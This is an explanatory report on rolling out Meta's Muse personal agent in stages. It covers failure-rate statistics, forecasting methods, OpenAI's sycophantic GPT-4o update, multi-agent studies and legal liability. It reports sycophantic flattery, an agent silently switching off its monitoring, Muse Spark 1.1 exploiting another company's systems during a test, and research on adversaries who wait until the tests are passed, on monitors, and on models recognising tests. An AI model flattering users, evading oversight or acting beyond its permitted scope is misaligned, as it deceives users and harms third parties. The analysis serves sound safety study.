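The table supports including an intermediate stage. With 1,000 testers, the company would wait ten days on average for the first sign that its agent fails ten times too often. With 100,000 users, it would probably find out on the first day, after about ten failures. If it went straight to 10 million users, it would find out just as surely, but failures would affect a thousand people a day.

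If one failure occurs among the planned actions, the company needs about 4.7 million actions in total to support the same rate. A rule fixed in advance matters here because the company might prefer to start a new count. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one per million actions has a 5% chance of completing 3 million actions without a failure. A company that runs 20 such trials without fixing anything has a 64% chance of at least one trial with no failures, which it could then announce.

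The calculation also assumes that someone notices and reports every failure. If users notice and report only one in ten, then no reports in 3 million actions supports a maximum failure rate of one in 100,000, not one in a million. For example, if an agent silently stops checking for concert tickets, its user may conclude that none were available.

A rollout can't show that failures are as rare as they would need to be with billions of users. If 3.6 billion people each used an agent for ten actions a day, a failure rate of one in 36 billion actions would produce about one failure a day. To support that rate, a company would need 108 billion actions without a failure. At Muse's present scale of about 2.5 million daily users, also with ten actions each, that would take almost 12 years.

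### Where the calculation goes wrong

Actions by the same person are not independent. Someone with a small, tidy inbox may use an agent for months without triggering a fault that appears only in a huge one, as Summer Yue's weeks of success with a test inbox illustrate. If a fault affects one person in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 people has an 82% chance of including none of them, however long it lasts. Detecting such faults therefore depends on how many people take part. A clean trial with 1,000 people supports only the claim that the fault affects fewer than about three in 1,000.

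A company therefore learns different things from the 300-day trial and the three-day trial, although both contain 3 million actions. The short trial covers a hundred times as many inboxes, while the long one allows time for the agent's memory to fill with old addresses and other people's secrets. A company that runs only short trials will miss problems that take months to appear.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an agent attempts each step of a dangerous task separately and fails every time. How reassuring those failures are depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and the agent gets 100 attempts at single steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has about a one-in-10-million chance of finishing the task. If it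 keeps its progress, the chance is about one in 6,000. In the paper's example, ten failures at each of four steps were enough to support a claim that the risk of completion was below 1% over 169 attempts if failures erased progress, but over only ten attempts if they didn't.

An agent with lasting memory can keep its progress, but an attacker can too, because a note planted in that memory may still be there a week later. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that their result holds only if each step is no easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

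An attack on 1,000 testers would earn little and alert the company, so a sensible attacker waits until the agent has 10 million users with payment cards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that a finite series of clean tests can't rule out an attacker who stays quiet until the system has passed and then strikes. Continued monitoring helps. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could withdraw approval at any time reduced security violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 assigned tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

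Early users are rarely typical either. Employees know what the product should do and where to report problems, and people who pay for an AI subscription have chosen to use AI. Meta says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so a clean record among employees would be only partial evidence about the public version.

Each new model also needs at least some fresh testing. Muse Spark 1.3 came out 28 days after version 1.2 and six days before Muse launched. In six days, 1,000 testers would complete 60,000 actions, which could support a claimed failure rate of about one in 20,000. Meta may have tested earlier builds of 1.3 for much longer, and most behaviour probably carries over between versions. But Meta can't know which behaviour has changed until it tests the new version.

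### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Rare failures can take a long time to appear, so researchers have tried to predict them from small tests. The best-known method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A model's output is partly random, so a model that usually refuses a harmful request might still comply once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls the chance of compliance the request's elicitation probability. The researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text, or estimate it by sending the same request hundreds of times.

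A test can therefore measure how close the model came to failing, even if it never failed. Jones and colleagues look only at the ten most dangerous requests in the test. They found that as the number of requests grows, the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten requests, then extend the curve to a larger n.

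Suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. These chances are one in 10⁶ and one in 10⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have about a one-in-460 chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a one-in-60 chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how developers could detect a risk of failure at 100,000 requests from a test of 1,000 that produced no failures.

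The researchers used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates could lead a company to release too early.

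A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true rate of one in 100, which might be intolerable, or one in 10,000, which might be fine. Jones and colleagues also forecast at most a thousandfold beyond their tests, and they assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers would not adapt. They tested written answers and multiple-choice questions, not an agent working in somebody's email account. Their most useful suggestion for a staged rollout may be to repeat the forecast during each stage, using fresh data, to estimate how much further the release can go at low risk.

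Several later studies try to get more from small samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it misbehaves more often, sampling from it, and correcting mathematically for the difference. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no misbehavior would support only the claim that the rate is below 0.6%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training models so that Jones and colleagues' method forecasts their risks more accurately.

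*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output, using only its responses to prompts. The researchers made such estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generate the prompts artificially, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

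OpenAI can draw realistic test prompts from its users' conversations, a source that outside researchers lack. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an older model, deleting its last reply and having the new model write another. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and compared its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with what happened after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around tenfold. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from difficult prompts.

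The method also largely prevents models from recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

Replay works less well for the rarest failures and for agents. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate still five times as high as one in a million. Replaying an agent's work is also dangerous, because the new model might send real emails. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of its own employees' agents at work. With enough background information, a model trying to distinguish the imitation from real records did hardly better than chance.

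Those agents wrote code. To do the same for a personal agent, a company would have to simulate shops, banks and impatient buyers, and get users' permission to replay their private conversations. A new product has no earlier conversations to replay, so its first users have to supply them.

### How Meta released Muse

In April 2026, Meta postponed the release of Muse, which employees knew as Hatch, to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" and "hit the minimum bar we needed to" before giving it to the public. He added that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake.

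Employees were still reporting mixed results in the week of the launch. One wrote that Muse had been so helpful with travel arrangements that it had become "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had to log in repeatedly, sometimes several times within a few minutes. The employee whose agent stopped checking for tickets after 15 minutes also found that it ignored other errors and sometimes switched off its monitoring for no apparent reason. The most serious report concerned the exposed iCloud photos.

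Meta launched Muse in the US anyway, on 8 September. It was for adults only, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. Any adult could download it, and Meta then promoted it heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use its other apps. Meta opened Muse to the UK on 24 November, six days after the Reuters report about the Signal messages and the bank balances.

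The April delay is evidence in Meta's favour because it shows that the company can stop, even when that means postponing the centrepiece of its AI strategy by several months. The launch-week reports are also less damning than they look, since testers are supposed to report faults, and Meta may have fixed the iCloud flaw before the launch or never shipped it. Meta didn't answer Paul's questions about the specific incidents.

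Meta hasn't published the minimum standard Muse had to meet before launch. If it was a certain rate of successful prompt injection, or no known way to expose private photos, outsiders could ask whether Muse met it. A general feeling among executives that the product was ready would be a much weaker standard, because Muse would almost certainly meet it once they wanted to launch. Meta may have had precise internal criteria, and it may have increased the number of US users gradually over the first days. But the visible steps were a release to employees, then to one large country, then to more countries, and Meta hasn't explained what result at any step would have prevented the next.

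Meta's handling of one Muse feature was closer to a proper staged rollout. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) describes an internal trial in which Muse could pass phone calls to a human contractor. One employee's insurance company had repeatedly hung up when Muse disclosed that it wasn't human, and a Meta executive said human help could raise the success rate of calls to well over 90%. But some employees worried about strangers handling their private information, and one read a transcript and complained that a contractor had made a racist remark. Meta withdrew the feature, and the executive called the way Meta had run the trial "a miss". The company said it would release a calling feature only when the feature was ready, with proper disclosures.

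### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had checked the update in most of the ways a careful company would, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about why those checks didn't help.

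Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impression and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

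OpenAI ran a small first stage and still missed the harm. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with, so some of the harm was counted as success. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the update, which probably made the model more agreeable.

The later stages were too short to catch the problem. OpenAI began the full release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A three-day pause at 1% of users might have revealed the problem with far fewer people affected, provided someone was checking for it.

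After the update, OpenAI addressed these gaps. It added sycophancy to its tests, planned an optional early phase for volunteers, and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if the new version compared well with the old one. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them.

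Developers could make the same mistake with personal agents. Meta can easily measure how many people return to Muse each day and how many purchases go through. An agent that stops asking awkward questions, promises buyers whatever they want and reads every notification for useful hints could improve both numbers. Rolling back an agent may also leave more harm behind than rolling back GPT-4o did. When OpenAI replaced the flattering model, most users had lost only some good advice, although a few may have acted on the bad advice. Replacing a faulty agent after four days would not undo the orders it had placed, the emails it had sent or the files it had deleted.

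### Harms that need many agents

A small stage can miss problems that arise between agents, because few of its agents will meet. If 1% of people have an agent and buyers and sellers meet at random, both will have agents in only one of every 10,000 sales. If half of all people have an agent, that rises to one in four. The chance that four friends ordering dinner together all have agents rises from one in 100 million to one in 16. Friends tend to adopt the same apps, so the real early figures are probably higher, but a trial with scattered volunteers would still include very few of these encounters.

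Experiments can create them directly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings in which people shared something limited, such as a budget or a calendar. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

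| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing machines before a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, with information spread over several calls | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

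The remaining setting was closest to everyday use of a product like Muse. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people ordered food or booked accommodation together, and one of them made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. In some scenarios the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent followed the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

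The agents usually passed the request on. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the text the model was processing when it paid included the message in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Agents also changed other people's choices. In about two thirds to three quarters of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs. Claude Opus 5, one of the two Claude models in the test, was the judge, and the researchers had not checked its ratings against human ones.

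When a simple software gate blocked the payment until the paying agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions were enough to make the team better than the single agent. Such problems can therefore be fixed, but a company has to find them first, and the researchers warn that agents from different companies may not have a shared coordinator or common instructions.

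Agents built on the same model may also all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents received identical information and had to decide where to send their requests. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.0 of eight possible jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about 5.1. The different numbers seem to have stopped the agents from acting in unison. They also improved results for a second model, but a third made the same choice whatever number it received.

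A few thousand agents trying to book the same restaurant at seven o'clock are a nuisance to one restaurant, but a few million might overwhelm a ticket seller or a bank's website, even if every agent is doing exactly what its owner asked. Other companies' reactions can also have side effects. Ma reports that network upgrades for blocking agents may have contributed to a recent surge in outages, which also inconvenience people who have never used an agent.

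*Worse Together* tested groups of at most 52 agents in artificial settings, so it can't predict what happens with millions. But it suggests a better way to choose early users, which is to release the agent to whole groups of people who deal with each other, such as the members of a sports club or the residents of a town. A company could then learn how agents interact long before half the country has one.

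### What a rollback can't undo

Returning to an old version stops new failures, but it can't take back an address that a stranger has already read. If planted text has entered an agent's memory, the old version will read it there, so the company may have to clean the memory too. The permission that let Muse see Signal notifications is a phone setting, so changing the model would not remove it.

For harms like these, a company should decide how large the next stage can be by asking how many victims it would accept. The 3/n rule gives a rough answer. After n actions without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of m actions could produce up to

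3 × m/n

failures on average. If the next stage has ten times as many actions as all the earlier ones together, that is 30 failures, whether the company is moving from a thousand actions to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. If the next stage has only as many actions as the earlier ones, it is 3.

A company could reasonably accept thirty calendar mistakes in order to find a fault, but not thirty cases in which an agent told a stranger that its user's home was empty. For the more serious fault, the company might only double the number of users at each step. Growing a thousandfold would then take about ten steps, instead of about three with tenfold growth at each step. Even three victims might be too many, and in that case the company should block the action outside the model rather than rely on a rollout to find the fault.

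A company can also release an agent's powers in stages. Users might first get an agent that reads email and drafts replies, then one that sends replies to people they already know, and only later one that writes to strangers or spends money. Mistakes in a draft do almost no harm, and they show whom the agent would have written to and what it would have given away. But users and the strangers the agent deals with behave differently when it can really act, and a draft can't show how a buyer, for example, would have replied.

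## Legal duties, liability and outside checks

No general law in the United States requires a company to release a personal agent in stages, keep an audit log of the agent's actions or publish a system card, so Meta could release Muse in whatever steps it chose. Most of the protections for Muse's users are promises Meta has made, and it could change many of them by changing the product.

### Rules for models and rules for products

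The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on AI, and it sets different duties for models, products and particular uses. Since August 2025, companies that supply new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that supply the most powerful models have extra duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. A company can meet many of the rules by testing the model alone, although a product may fail much more or less often than the model inside it.

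Another duty, in effect since August 2026, does apply to the product. A company must design an AI system that deals directly with people so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. When Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Matt Robb's account, the buyer was in Toronto, so EU law didn't apply. If the buyer had been in Lyon, there would be a question of whether they knew an AI had written the message.

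The Act also requires automatic logs and effective human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include listed uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Most of these duties were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The delay would make little difference to an agent that books restaurants, shops and answers mail, because those tasks are not on the list.

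California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that deletes all the email in someone's inbox would fall far below that threshold.

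| Rule | What it covers | Measures it requires | What it leaves out for a personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports for the most powerful models | Failures caused by memory, permissions or payment tools |
| EU AI Act, transparency | The product | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | What the agent may do |
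| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Logs, human oversight and risk management | Ordinary shopping, email and travel |
| California's SB 53 | The most powerful models | A safety framework, model reports and incident reports | Everyday losses |
| EU data protection law | Personal data, including data about non-users | Security, a legal basis for using the data, and rights to see and delete it | Mistakes that involve no personal data |
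| US federal and state consumer protection law | The product and what the company claims about it | No particular measure, but a ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Most harms, until they have happened |

The last row probably matters most for Muse in the US, because it can make a promise close to a legal duty. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company breaks the law if it misleads consumers about something important to their decisions, even if the claim was voluntary. State laws work similarly. Meta promised that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it and that users see a "complete audit trail". If either promise were false, a regulator could act. A regulator would find it very hard to bring a case over the expectation that mistakes will be "much less frequent", because it contains no number.

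A precise safety promise is more useful to customers than a vague one, but it is also easier to enforce against the company that made it. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer a vague promise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025, mainly because of possible harm to children, it ordered Meta, OpenAI and several other companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions. That inquiry could affect Muse if children get past its age check, but it concerned companionship, not purchases or email.

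Several public bodies have published guidance specifically for AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a framework in January 2026 that advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and inform its users. NIST began an initiative on standards for agents the following month. This guidance addresses the risks of personal agents more directly than either of the AI laws, but it is voluntary. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considers a business as responsible for what its AI agent does to customers as for what its staff do. This is its interpretation of existing consumer law, which courts can enforce. The interpretation helps customers more when a shop's agent misleads them than when their own agent makes a mistake.

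### A wrong purchase

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, asks Muse to buy her brother Leo an espresso machine for up to $250 and have it sent to his flat. Muse finds one for $240, and Dana approves the payment. The machine turns out to take only capsules, which Leo never uses.

Paul reported that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, so Meta's starting position is that Dana bears the loss. Meta took the same position earlier, after it bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* describes how the company made users solely responsible for whatever their agents did or failed to do there.

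Dana paid through Link, which belongs to Stripe. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), a user who connects an agent to Link authorises every purchase the agent makes, except in the case of a technical failure on Stripe's side. This includes purchases that the user didn't intend, that depart from their instructions or that are caused by "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The terms also exclude an agent's purchases from Link's protection for US users against unauthorised transactions.

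Dana's approval covered less than she may have thought. When Muse launched, Stripe announced that users would approve the total of every purchase in the chat. Muse pays with the method saved in Link at more than a million businesses, and elsewhere with a single-use card "scoped to the approved purchase". But Link tells users that they approve only the amount, and that they are responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. The payment system can therefore enforce the $240 limit, but it can't ensure that Muse buys the right machine.

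Link handles complaints about charges itself, but sends users to the shop about deliveries and to the agent's platform if the agent chose the wrong thing. If a user asks within 120 days, Link may refund up to $500 for problems such as a double charge or a charge made without the user's biometric approval. It won't review a purchase just because the agent picked something the user didn't intend, so it sends Dana to Meta, whose terms make her responsible. Meta may still choose to help her, but she will probably do better by asking the shop to take the machine back.

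Muse's insurance could help at this point. Link's *What's covered with protections?* lists up to $250 per claim for returns without fees and up to $500 for damage, loss or theft. Muse purchases also get a refund guarantee that ordinary Link purchases don't. These amounts are reasonable for a product whose users spend a little over $200 at a time. If the shop accepts the machine but deducts $36 for restocking and $20 for postage, the returns cover should pay the $56. Dana has 90 days, according to Link's *When does my protection start and end?*

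She would be worse off if Muse had bought the wrong concert tickets. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes tickets of any kind, used goods, perishable items, vehicles and anything made to order. This list includes many purchases people might want an agent to make, such as a flight or a second-hand bicycle. It does not exclude mistakes by the agent, so a new machine of the wrong type may qualify, depending on the insurer's full terms.

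Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) also limits eligibility to US residents, so UK users were not covered when Muse launched there in November. Two insurance companies provide the cover, and Stripe owes the customer nothing if they refuse to pay. Stripe can end the programme at any time, although purchases already covered normally stay covered. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three payment paths, and a purchase made without Link would presumably not be covered.

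US payment law does little for Dana because she approved the charge. She can dispute it with her bank, but the shop delivered what Muse ordered. State laws on electronic contracts allow software to make binding agreements, and Stripe's terms rely on them. These laws let people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 with no chance to correct it, but here the mistake came from software acting for the buyer.

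If Muse had spent the $240 without asking, Dana's case would be stronger. For debit payments, federal law usually limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if she reports them within two business days, and a contract can't waive this right. But if a customer gives someone her card, the law generally treats that person as authorised, at least until she tells the bank otherwise. Stripe's terms treat a connected agent similarly. Courts don't seem to have settled whether that treatment is correct, especially when planted text causes the payment.

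Dana would also need evidence. Link says users can review the agent's actions in a log, but according to its terms, an agent may put inaccurate information into the transaction history. So she should also keep the shop's receipt and her chat with Muse.

Any dispute with Stripe would go to individual arbitration, and Stripe's liability is generally capped at the greater of $200 or the price of the order. Hardly anyone will go to arbitration over a purchase as small as a coffee machine. If the same fault cost 50,000 people $240 each, they would lose $12 million in total, but the terms would prevent them from suing Stripe together.

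European consumers have stronger legal protection than Americans. EU law on digital services covers many free products whose users supply personal data, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms in consumer contracts. A clause that made Dana liable for every fault in Meta's software would be easier to challenge in Germany than in Ohio.

### An address given to a stranger

Suppose that, while comparing prices, Muse also wrote to a man selling a used espresso machine and gave him Leo's address. The man turns up at night expecting $150. When Leo says he knows nothing about it, the man kicks the door, causing $400 in damage.

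Leo isn't a customer of Meta or Stripe, so their terms, including any arbitration agreement, don't bind him. But Link's insurance doesn't help him, because it covers purchases and Muse bought nothing from the man. Leo has to find someone who is legally responsible and can pay.

The seller is the obvious person for Leo to sue, if Leo can find out who he is. Dana might be liable if she was careless, for instance if she had let Muse message strangers without asking her although it had given out an address before. Leo could also argue that Meta was negligent or that Muse's design was defective. He would have to prove that the address came from Muse and that a reasonable design would have withheld it. American courts also disagree on when software counts as a product for design-defect claims. The best evidence would be in Dana's chat history and audit log, which she may not want to hand over if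 she could be blamed. The claim would be even harder to win if the seller had frightened Leo but broken nothing.

Muse's terms can settle whether Meta or Dana ultimately pays, but they can't take away Leo's right to sue Meta. That right may make little difference in practice, since a lawyer would cost far more than the door.

A new EU directive will make some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm caused by defects, including injury and damage to private property, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Muse is due to launch in the EU two days earlier, on 7 December, but a version that Meta substantially changes later may count as a new product. Leo would still have to show that Muse was defective, and a court might decide that the kick rather than the software caused the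 damage.

EU data protection law would also give him rights against Meta before anyone came to his door. He could ask whether the company held his address, request its deletion and, if Meta had broken the law, claim compensation. The encrypted version of Muse could make these rights harder to use, since Meta would find it difficult to search data it can't read.

### The states' investigation of Muse

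A state attorney general can act for people who would never sue on their own, and the arbitration clause in a user's contract doesn't bind the state. On 23 November 2026, five days after Paul's report about the bank balances and the Signal message, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his announcement did not name the other states.

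Knudsen sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which attorneys general use to formally request documents before deciding whether to sue. He wants every document on how Meta uses data from Muse's users, on minors' use of Muse and on how well the age check works. He also asked about any profile or page created "for every person in the user's life". Meta has 30 days to respond, which makes its answer due shortly before Christmas.

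The question about profiles is the most unusual part because it concerns people who never accepted Muse's terms. An investigator can ask on their behalf what Muse has stored about them.

Knudsen called the reports "troubling allegations", and they remain unproven. He is investigating whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* describes bank balances leaking between accounts through shared chat links. Paul's report does not give that explanation. Unlike a worried employee, a state can go to court to get the records that could settle the question.

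Meta has good reason to take state investigations seriously. In August 2026, it agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement over claims that it knowingly failed to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. *AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 2026) describes it as the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from those with the tobacco companies in the 1990s. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the settlement equals roughly one month of revenue. The settlement also requires changes to the apps, but it came after years of alleged harm.

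### Bug bounties and hired testers

Outsiders can sometimes find a fault before it hurts anyone. By early 2025, Meta had run a bug bounty for 14 years. Its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) says experienced researchers could test unreleased features in private programmes, like the one Sheasha mentions for Muse.

Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection against one Muse user. That is a lot of money for a researcher, but a working attack could be worth more to a criminal. Taking $200 from each of 10,000 users would bring in $2 million. But the bounty is legal and much less risky, so it should attract many people who would never consider crime.

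A bounty works best for faults that a researcher can demonstrate and an engineer can repair. The keyboard sale might not have qualified, because Meta found that every privacy control had worked. A confusing permission, or an agent that is slightly too accommodating to strangers, might not qualify either. Bounties also give Meta information that it doesn't have to publish, so users can't tell how many serious faults researchers found.

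Hired testers can work more systematically, but the developer chooses them and usually decides what becomes public. Their tests can also go wrong. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. This happened because Irregular, the company running the test, made a mistake in the set-up. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is more useful for the outline of the incident than for details. The incident involved the predecessor of the model Muse uses, not the Muse product itself. Similar incidents had involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

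This is a poor argument against outside testing, because the test showed what the model would do when it had the chance. But the other company had not agreed to take part. A rule requiring independent tests would also have to require testers to contain them properly, and make someone financially liable when they don't.

Journalists provide a cheaper check. Reuters needed only a few ordinary devices and some outside help for its Signal tests. It could publish the results without asking Meta first, which many hired testers can't do.

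### Why banks and shops refuse agents

JPMorgan Chase and Amazon can keep agents off their own sites without waiting for a regulator. Paul reports that banks and retailers are responding to the risk that agents will make mistakes, exploit loopholes or pursue a goal in harmful ways. Banks have a further reason to be careful, because a customer whose agent sends money to a fraudster will ask the bank for it back, and the law on who bears the loss is unclear.

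Meta's answer, as with the Signal messages, is that users have granted the permissions. On this view, an agent is a tool, and a customer who may log in to her account should be free to use a tool to do so. That is a reasonable argument about convenience, but it doesn't address the bank's concern. Even if the customer consents to a risk to her own money, she can't decide for the bank who will pay if something goes wrong.

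Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, arguing that Perplexity had disguised its agent as an ordinary browser and that a retailer may decide which software can access its site. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same rights as the person it works for, and that Amazon was protecting its advertising, since an agent doesn't look at sponsored products. Both companies have commercial interests in the dispute. Amazon has its own agent that buys from other companies' websites, so it evidently doesn't consider all shopping by agents too dangerous.

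A complete ban also gives developers little reason to improve, because it shuts out safe and careless agents alike. Amazon's ban on Muse, which Ma reported, would presumably stay in place even if prompt injection became rarer. Banks and shops would have more influence on safety if they published conditions for access, such as signed requests, a spending limit and a promise by the developer to cover losses from its agent's errors. A large bank could then secure by contract some safeguards that regulators have not required. A small bank would have less bargaining power, so its customers might get worse terms.

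### The dispute over mandatory standards

Mark Zuckerberg argues that companies already have enough incentive to build safe products because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal risks. Paul reports that Zuckerberg has dismissed calls for industry-wide AI safety standards, citing Muse's isolated machines and its users' control over connected apps.

There is some evidence that companies will make agents safer without a law requiring it. Meta postponed Muse for months to make it more secure, isolated each user's agent and offered large rewards for breaking it, though no law specific to agents required this. People can also delete Muse in seconds, while they can't leave a bank or a power company that quickly. Standards also have drawbacks. Rules written in early 2026 might have concentrated on chatbots, and a compliance department that Meta can afford could be too expensive for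 a small competitor. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, so companies with similar incentives disagreed about the burden.

Critics reply that the incentives don't cover all the harm. Trust matters to a company mainly when the injured person is a customer who knows what went wrong, and Leo is not a customer. Legal risk matters only as far as victims can recover their losses. Suppose a fault will cause $10 million in losses, and Meta could fix it beforehand for $2 million. Society would gain $8 million from the repair. But if Meta expects to pay for only 5% of the losses, or $500,000, the repair costs it $1.5 million more than it saves. Damage to its reputation might make up the difference, but only if people hear about the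 fault and blame Meta.

Terms that make users responsible reduce the share that the company pays. They also fit poorly with the usual meaning of "agent". A human agent, such as a broker, can bind a client to a purchase but usually owes the client loyalty in return. Stripe's terms make an AI agent's purchases binding on the user. But people may wrongly believe that such an agent has a duty to work in its user's best interest, Calli Schroeder writes in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published by the privacy group EPIC. A human broker would also normally have to tell the client about a commission like the fee Meta plans to collect from businesses.

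Critics also argue that customers can't reward the safer of two agents if the companies don't publish comparable failure rates. Disclosure of these rates is mostly voluntary, and Meta has not published a prompt injection rate for the complete product. A standard could address this without prescribing a design, for example by requiring every large provider to run the same tests and publish the results. Zuckerberg's objection is weaker against such a rule than against one that specifies how engineers must build a sandbox.

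The settlement over children's safety offers evidence for both sides. Zuckerberg can point out that $17.1 billion is a real legal risk, and that the states imposed it without any AI standard. But the people who negotiated it apparently don't think lawsuits are enough. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online. One difference between social media and personal agents favours Zuckerberg, because a wrong charge on a bank statement is much easier to notice than the gradual effect of an app on a teenager.

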